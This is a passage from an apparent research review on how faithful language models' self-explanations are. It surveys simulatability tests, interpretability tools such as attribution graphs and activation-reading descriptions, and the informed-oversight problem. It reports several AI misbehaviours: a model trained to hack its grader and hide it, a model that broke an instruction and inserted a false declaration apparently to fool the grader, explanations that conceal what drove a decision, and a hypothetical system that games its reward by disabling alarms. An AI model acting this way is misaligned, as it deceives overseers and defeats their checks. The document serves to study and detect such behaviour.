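$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30%. This is the number of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected, minus the number of correct ones they spoiled, as a share of the predictions that were originally wrong. A negative value means that the predictor did better without the explanations.

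The test works only if the explanation is relevant to the second input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The second input is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not help the predictor here, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

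### Results for 18 models

That study, from February 2026, introduced the normalised gain and took its inputs from seven public datasets. Six contain records of people, and the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, income, or the outcome of a bank's marketing. The researchers paired real records that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors.

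Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). The table shows six of the models, with the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
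| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped the better predictors less. The two strongest were right 78–79% of the time without explanations and improved by about 5 percentage points with them, while the other three improved by 11 or 12. Explanations corrected a little under a quarter of the two strongest predictors' errors and about a third of the others'.

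The weaker predictors also tended to predict that the answer would change when it did not. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced that to 20.4%. Part of the gain may therefore come from explanations making the original answer seem less likely to change, whatever reasons they give.

Self-explanations may help people predict a model's answers much less than they help language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language model that took the same test agreed with people's guesses only about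 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for human participants.

### Explanations that misled the predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. These include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

Some explanations were clearly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would avoid taking action when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died both times, which suggests that sex influenced the choice, but the explanation was based on a neutral principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly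 on the same question.

Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes records. All four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative gains on the dilemmas, including −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

The income records showed no such sign of concealment. Highly misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but they were more common when education or occupation differed. The researchers conclude that the problem is mostly poor description of how models use relevant information, rather than concealment of social bias. This is reasonable, but if race rarely changed an answer, the test had few chances to detect concealment of racial bias.

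Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only some of the remaining errors. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would do. Its normalised gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the gain from the models' own explanations.

### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

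An explanation might help predict a model's behavior simply because it points out facts any sensible reader would consider relevant. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
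| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

An explanation from another model provided about nine-tenths of the normalised gain. That model had no access to the computation being explained, so most of the gain can't depend on such access.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found something similar with questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3's chain of thought raised a predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting other models. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. A chain of thought may work through parts of the passage that the next question is also about, which would help predict any model that reads the passage correctly.

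One case illustrates the small advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and longer service, the models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted the model's answer when they had its own explanation, and all were wrong when they had the other model's.

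*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes this advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from the chain of thought, which a model can consult while writing its explanation, but the Gemma models, which do not write one, also had an advantage of 1.7 points. The advantage could also have a simpler cause, which is that a model that generally treats length of service as important will tend both to decide on that basis and to mention it, even if it has no information about how it reached this particular answer.

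### Asking a model to reverse its own answer

Another test makes the model predict itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave ten models a text to classify, such as a film review. Each model classified the text, edited it as little as possible so that its own answer should change, and then classified the edited version. A model that had called a review negative might replace "dull" with "engaging", for example. If $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to text $i$ and $x_i'$ is the edited text, the *flip rate* is

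$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i') \ne f(x_i)\bigr],$$

the share of the $N$ edits that changed the answer.

On average, each doubling of model size came with a rise of 11.9 percentage points. When the researchers had models list the words behind their answer before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but they often changed the answer less reliably. So an edit can look like a better explanation even when it is a worse guide to the model.

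By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear size trend among proprietary models. The largest Claude model had a lower normalised gain than the mid-sized one. The two studies are easier to reconcile when the average is broken down. On film reviews with the basic instructions, the flip rate for Llama models rose from 3% at one billion parameters to 80% at eight billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. The average rate would have implied a further 37 points, which is impossible from 80%. The normalised gain for Qwen 3 models also rose steeply from 11.0% at the smallest size, then only from 33.9% to 35.6% between the two largest. Size seems to matter a lot for weak models and much less afterwards, and the proprietary models are probably all past that point. (The flattening is not universal. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the flip rate for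 Llama models still rose from 65% at eight billion parameters to 87% at 70 billion.)

The tests also measure different abilities. A model can flip its verdict on a review by writing something that almost any reader would call positive, which requires skill with language but little self-knowledge. The flip rate was not compared with the rate for another model's edits, so it cannot separate language skill from self-knowledge.

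### Objections to the existing tests

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and assume that a model which reasons in the same way will give similar answers to similar inputs. But a language model's answer can change when a comma is removed, when the model is asked for an explanation, or from one run to the next. A changed answer may therefore have nothing to do with the reasons in the explanation.

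Other tests delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. These tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently. A language model may still guess the sentiment of a review after every emotional word is deleted, because it can use what it learned in training. Artificial inputs can also cause a model to refuse, or contain patterns that it exploits.

These objections are strongest against a verdict that an explanation is unfaithful. Unstable answers make a model harder to predict, so they would normally lower the gain rather than create one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also used real records, estimated the effect of random variation for two models, and got similar results with three prompt wordings for one model. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

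### Training models to give faithful explanations

If researchers can score an explanation against a model's behaviour, they can also reward the model for a good score. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with two eight-billion-parameter models. They inserted either a random word or a hint about someone's opinion into each question. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must decide whether Jordan wants to help or to take credit. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy.

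The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so always mentioning them would earn the same average reward as never mentioning them. The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether the model mentioned an insertion and whether the insertion had changed its answer. If the model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.6 means that the two match for 80% of them.

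| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 3, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

With inserted opinions, the skill transferred very well to new datasets for Qwen 3 but only partly for Llama 3.1. With random words, it hardly transferred at all. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak, with a best correlation of 0.18 for Llama 3.1. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which kind of training produced that result. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the models' answers, and they never updated these labels. The models may therefore have learned partly to describe their earlier behavior.

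A model that can detect an influence on its answer may still not mention it. The researchers trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this but still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models of up to 235 billion parameters, rewarding chains of thought that helped a predictor anticipate the model's answers. With planted hints, training added 35 points to a score that combines detected influences and avoided false alarms. With ordinary related questions, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement did not extend to hints that argued *against* an answer. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before this training, but they gained more from it. These results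 suggest that developers can teach models to report particular kinds of influence, but not yet to explain themselves well in general.

### Predicting well but misdescribing the process

An explanation can predict a model's decisions well and still name the wrong factor. The bank's model, for example, printed "debt too high for income" but relied on the postcode. Pairs of real records may not reveal such an error if the two factors nearly always occur together. Researchers could invent records that separate them, but artificial inputs have the problems that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe.

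Training can widen this gap by changing the behaviour instead of the explanation. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model write rules for how it handles certain requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. In one experiment, they trained it to write rules that fitted its existing behaviour, and another model's success at predicting its refusals rose from 36% to 92%. In another, they trained its behaviour to fit the rules, and failures on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

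Either kind of training can make a rule a good guide to what the model will do, even if the model doesn't use the rule, or anything like it, to respond to requests. The model might instead react to certain words that happened to be common in the harmful requests used for training. An auditor could then rely on the rule for requests similar to those in training, but its prediction might be wrong for a harmful request that avoids those words.

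## Comparing a model's explanations with its internal computation

An auditor has to look inside the network to check whether a model uses the rules it has written. Researchers have tried to label the numbers there, trace how they lead to an answer, and compare what they find with the model's explanation.

### Tracing an answer through the network

A language model breaks text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at that token is a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Much of the calculation happens in *neurons*, small units that respond to patterns in the list and add to its values.

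Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a *replacement model* to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The replacement model has 30 million units, called *features*, of which only a few are active at a time. Here, "feature" means a part of the network's activity rather than a part of the input, such as an applicant's income. The researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

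Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the minor contributions, and grouped similar features. In the resulting *attribution graph*, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together promote "Austin". Some "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

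The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they swapped the "Texas" features for "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had labeled the features before measuring these effects. Such interventions show that a feature influences the output, which nobody had shown for the concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

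### How Claude added 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and ends in a feature for "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, and in it a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

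The researchers asked Claude how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before.

Claude's reply explains well why 95 is correct, but it misdescribes how Claude reached 95. Claude described a sequence of steps that included adding the tens digits separately, and neither path in the graph does this. The mismatch remains even if "carrying" is read loosely to cover the estimate of 92, which already allows for the ones adding up to more than ten. Behavioural tests would probably miss the mismatch, because there is no planted hint for the explanation to leave out, and a reader who believed the explanation would correctly predict Claude's answers to other easy sums.

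Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. The same reasoning applies to many other skills, so the example is more worrying than an isolated mistake.

This is still one example from one model, so it can't show how often self-explanations are wrong. Claude answered in a single word, without a chain of thought. If it had written out the digits and the carry first, that text could have been part of the computation. The graph is also incomplete, so not finding a carrying step in it is weaker evidence than finding the two paths.

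The evidence for the last-digit feature is particularly good because the feature also appears when nobody has asked for a sum. Claude uses it to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

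### Faithful and unfaithful working

The same method can show whether a chain of thought matches the computation behind it. In one problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirmed that it worked from the square root of 64. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, by 5. The prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this by dividing 4 by 5.

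Suppressing the features for 4 and for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, Claude's working changed to reach that answer. In the square-root problem, it reached the correct result whatever they suggested. A hint test can show that a hint changed an answer, and the graph also shows where the hint entered the working.

However, Lindsey and colleagues chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would have a harder task. The graph also couldn't show why Claude used the suggested answer at all, because that depends on *attention*, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, and the method takes the attention pattern as given.

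### What tracing misses and what it can invent

The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The replacement model does not reproduce Claude's activity exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. A graph that shows no sign of deception is therefore only weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, because the graph may omit the relevant computation.

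Methods of this kind can also find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, several ways of interpreting networks, including some that test for causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Méloux and colleagues point out. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, which would catch many of these errors.

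A successful intervention can also mislead. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single list of numbers that pushes a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. Hewitt optimised the list to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary features behave the same way. But some of the interventions on Claude used unnatural strengths. To make it produce synonyms instead of antonyms, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, and at that strength a feature may have effects it doesn't have in ordinary use.

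Two leading groups have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

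### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers use a replacement model because the original neurons are hard to interpret. Most gave up on interpreting them directly because of cases like a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread them across overlapping sets of neurons.

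Several results from 2026 challenge that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons could describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features, and used neurons to trace circuits directly. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence.

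Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. By this count, roughly 90% of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be related ideas. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither letter sequence.

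These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds mainly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone has to decide whether these topics count as one job or several, and how weak a response to ignore.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so neither directly confirms the other, but both suggest that neurons are easier to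 interpret than most researchers thought.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argues that a model needs few of its neurons at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the paper's figures come from one model, in which keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per token raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

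This is consistent with the claim that each neuron is readable, but it means that a neuron-by-neuron explanation of a larger model's answer has many more parts. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how they work together, as with the pixels of a radio chip.

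Others have questioned how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that people study networks partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Labels based on ordinary text may be a poor guide there. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position and expects concepts to overlap in the shared list of numbers that the layers pass along, but not in the neurons.

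*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Asking a model to notice an inserted concept

Checking self-explanations against attribution graphs takes a lot of work for each answer. Researchers can instead put a known concept into the network and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026) calls this *concept injection* in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025. The researcher finds the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, adds that pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, they can tell a correct report from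 an invented one.

VentureBeat reported that Claude succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Models often added details that nobody could verify. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best.

A success rate means little without trials in which nothing is injected, because a model that always claimed to notice something would detect every injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm, and half of the trials contain an injection. If the model reports one, it is certainly there. If the model reports nothing, the chance that there was one is still

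$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%.$$

So a positive report is informative, but the lack of one hardly changes the odds.

Large open-source models can often detect that something is unusual after an injection without being able to name the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A general mechanism for detecting unusual activity could produce this result. Reporting what led to an ordinary answer is much harder, because there may have been no unusual activity to detect.

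The experiments count against the strongest form of Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument, that a language model has no information about its own process. A model's general habits of reasoning might explain why its own explanations predict its behavior slightly better than another model's do, but they can't explain how it correctly reports a concept that a researcher has just inserted. Macar and colleagues found that models detected these insertions best when they took the role of an assistant, and they attribute this largely to the training that follows the initial training on text.

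### Which parts of its processing a model can report

A model may have access to some of its processing and not to the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, tries to identify the part that a model can put into words. It introduces a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the lens uses the average

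$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction measures how a tiny change at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer, at the same token or a later token $t'$. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the general effect of the activations instead of their effect in one conversation. Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model write, now or later.

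When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to the summary on Anthropic's website, the model can also recall simple facts and use correct grammar without them. This might explain the addition example. If the last-digit look-up is part of the automatic processing, Claude could not report it and would have had to describe a method it had read about. Models might then explain their deliberate reasoning better than their automatic steps.

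However, the lens probably gives an incomplete picture. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

### Training models to describe internal activity

Methods for reading internal activity matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey's priorities update, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Attribution graphs, one such method, take expertise to interpret, so researchers have trained language models to read activations and describe them in plain language.

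In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, a suspect model had learned to help users guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it. The *activation oracle* identified both the word and the goal from the suspect model's activations. The researchers had chosen the word, so they could easily check the answer.

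A correct answer does not prove that the oracle found anything hidden, though. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. If the text mentions leaves and branches, any good reader could guess "tree". The paper tries to improve oracles by using better training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task.

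An oracle can also use the question itself to guess an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason about memorable brand names.

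Their main method uses no questions. It trains two copies of the model being studied. The *verbaliser* turns a list of activations $h$ into a short description, and the *reconstructor* uses only this description to produce an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original list. Training rewards descriptions that lead to good estimates. With $\bar{h}$ as the average list, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

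A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbaliser reached about half of its final score after learning only to summarise what the model had read. Before the main training, the researchers taught it to imitate summaries of the text leading up to each token, and this alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Another Claude model wrote the summaries and was told to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The descriptions therefore started as one model's guesses about another, and the later training rewarded reconstruction but did not directly reward truth.

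### How researchers check the descriptions

The two copies could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether editing a description changed the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it plans to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers took the description of that plan, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Some of the altered lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a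 cat".

This edit might have just made "mouse" a more likely word, but another experiment avoided that problem. The prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even number when asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than when they added a random list of numbers. The experiment is evidence that a description can capture something real, but it does not show that descriptions usually do, because the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

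An interpretation is also more credible when different methods support it. In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was reading the problem.

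Descriptions of what a model believes are harder to check because nobody can observe those beliefs directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, descriptions from 16% of the transcripts suggested that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The researchers checked the descriptions indirectly by rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. Signs of suspicion became less common or stayed at the same level in all eleven.

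These results suggest that the measure changes in the expected direction, but they do not show that 16% is the true rate. A transcript counted toward the 16% if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. In a test involving blackmail, this method found less suspicion than Claude openly wrote down.

The descriptions can also help an auditor find a model's hidden motives. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing program without access to the training data found this motive in under 3% of attempts when it had only other tools, and in 12–15% when it could read the descriptions, so most attempts still missed it.

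### Descriptions that are themselves unfaithful

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes are right more often than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training even as the reconstructions improved, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more truthful description.

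Readers can catch these errors by checking the original passage, but they have no such text to check when a description is about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things that the activations do not contain. Its account is also a post-hoc explanation and can be as unfaithful as a self-explanation.

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program declaring that it had not used one. Its written output gave no reason. Descriptions of its internal activity presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. The program shows that the declaration is false, but researchers would need further evidence to find out whether Claude wrote it to fool the grader. For example, they could change the activity that the descriptions refer to and see whether the false line disappears.

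## Training systems to explain themselves to overseers who know less

Researchers can spend weeks finding out why a model wrote one false line in a program, but an overseer usually has to accept or reject an output soon after seeing it. The overseer's job would be easier if developers could train systems to explain their outputs well enough for people to judge them. Researchers were arguing about this idea years before language models could write fluent explanations.

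### A tool that presents its plans

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that it assumed an advanced AI would be an *agent*, which acts on the world to achieve a goal. He thought such an AI could be a *tool* like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide.

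*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of the critique, describes a tool as a program that first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. An agent does the same calculation, then carries out the action. Because neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in how it displays its results.

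Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the summary is itself a hard problem. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold into the promised shape. Requiring plans to be understandable gives the program another target, which it may meet in a way people don't want. In one example from the discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program's answer is that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

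People can often judge a recommendation without following the whole tree of positions, though Yudkowsky was right that nobody can follow it. A player can try the pawn move in many games, and a laboratory can make the protein, determine its shape and test it on cancer cells. Engineers measured the pixelated radio filters, and Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, before anyone could explain either. These checks need a specification, but they don't rely on the system's own explanation of its work.

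Yudkowsky's conclusion holds better for plans that people can try only once, for harms that take twenty years to appear, and for plans that interfere with the test itself. One commenter on Karnofsky's post worried that people would follow big, complicated plans for something important without really understanding why.

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that nothing optimises the summary. Developers now train language models partly on human ratings, and this training favours whatever explanations the raters like. A system that only answers questions could therefore learn to give misleading explanations without anyone intending it.

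### Recognising a hidden copy

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a related difficulty, which he called the *informed oversight* problem. Suppose an overseer wants a system to write original stories and gives each story a score. The system could take an obscure story and change it enough to hide the copying. The overseer would have to search everything ever published to find the source, while the system needs only the one story it copied. Training won't favour originality if the copy and an original story get the same score, and it will favour copying if that produces better stories.

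Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more generally. A system A produces an output $y$ and receives a reward $B(y)$ from an overseer B, who wants outputs with a high true value $U(y)$. The reward encourages A to aim for $U$ only if $B(y)$ is a good estimate of $U(y)$ given everything A knows. This can fail even if B is more capable overall, because A may have produced $y$ using information that B never considered.

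In the first of Arbital's two examples, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid that has many solutions, and B wants to know whether the entries are part of a complete solution. B can solve the puzzle but will probably find a different solution. In the second, B wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages.

An explanation helps much more with the Sudoku, because A can justify its entries by showing the rest of the grid, as a commenter on the page points out. A could prove that a picture is bad by revealing the message, but it has no short proof that a picture is good. Plagiarism is similar, since naming the source proves that a story is a copy, but nothing comparable proves that it is original.

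The overseer could reject everything she doesn't understand. Christiano objects that this would permanently rule out many useful things an AI system could do, such as producing a design for a particle accelerator supported by an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The rule would also exclude Chenna and Hashemi's radio chips from the University of Southern California. Developers who apply it would fall behind those who don't. It is also hard to apply because every action has some consequences that nobody understands, so the overseer still has to decide which gaps in her understanding matter.

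The overseer could instead accept whatever has worked so far, but the system may have information showing that this success was only apparent. Christiano describes an owner who rewards a security system whenever there is no sign of an attack. Disabling the alarms would earn the same reward as stopping the attackers.

### Paying for explanations

Another of Christiano's proposals was to have the system submit an explanation with each output and to reward it for both. If $E$ is the overseer's evaluation, $I$ measures how much the explanation tells her, and $k$ sets the size of the bonus, the reward is

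$$E + kI.$$

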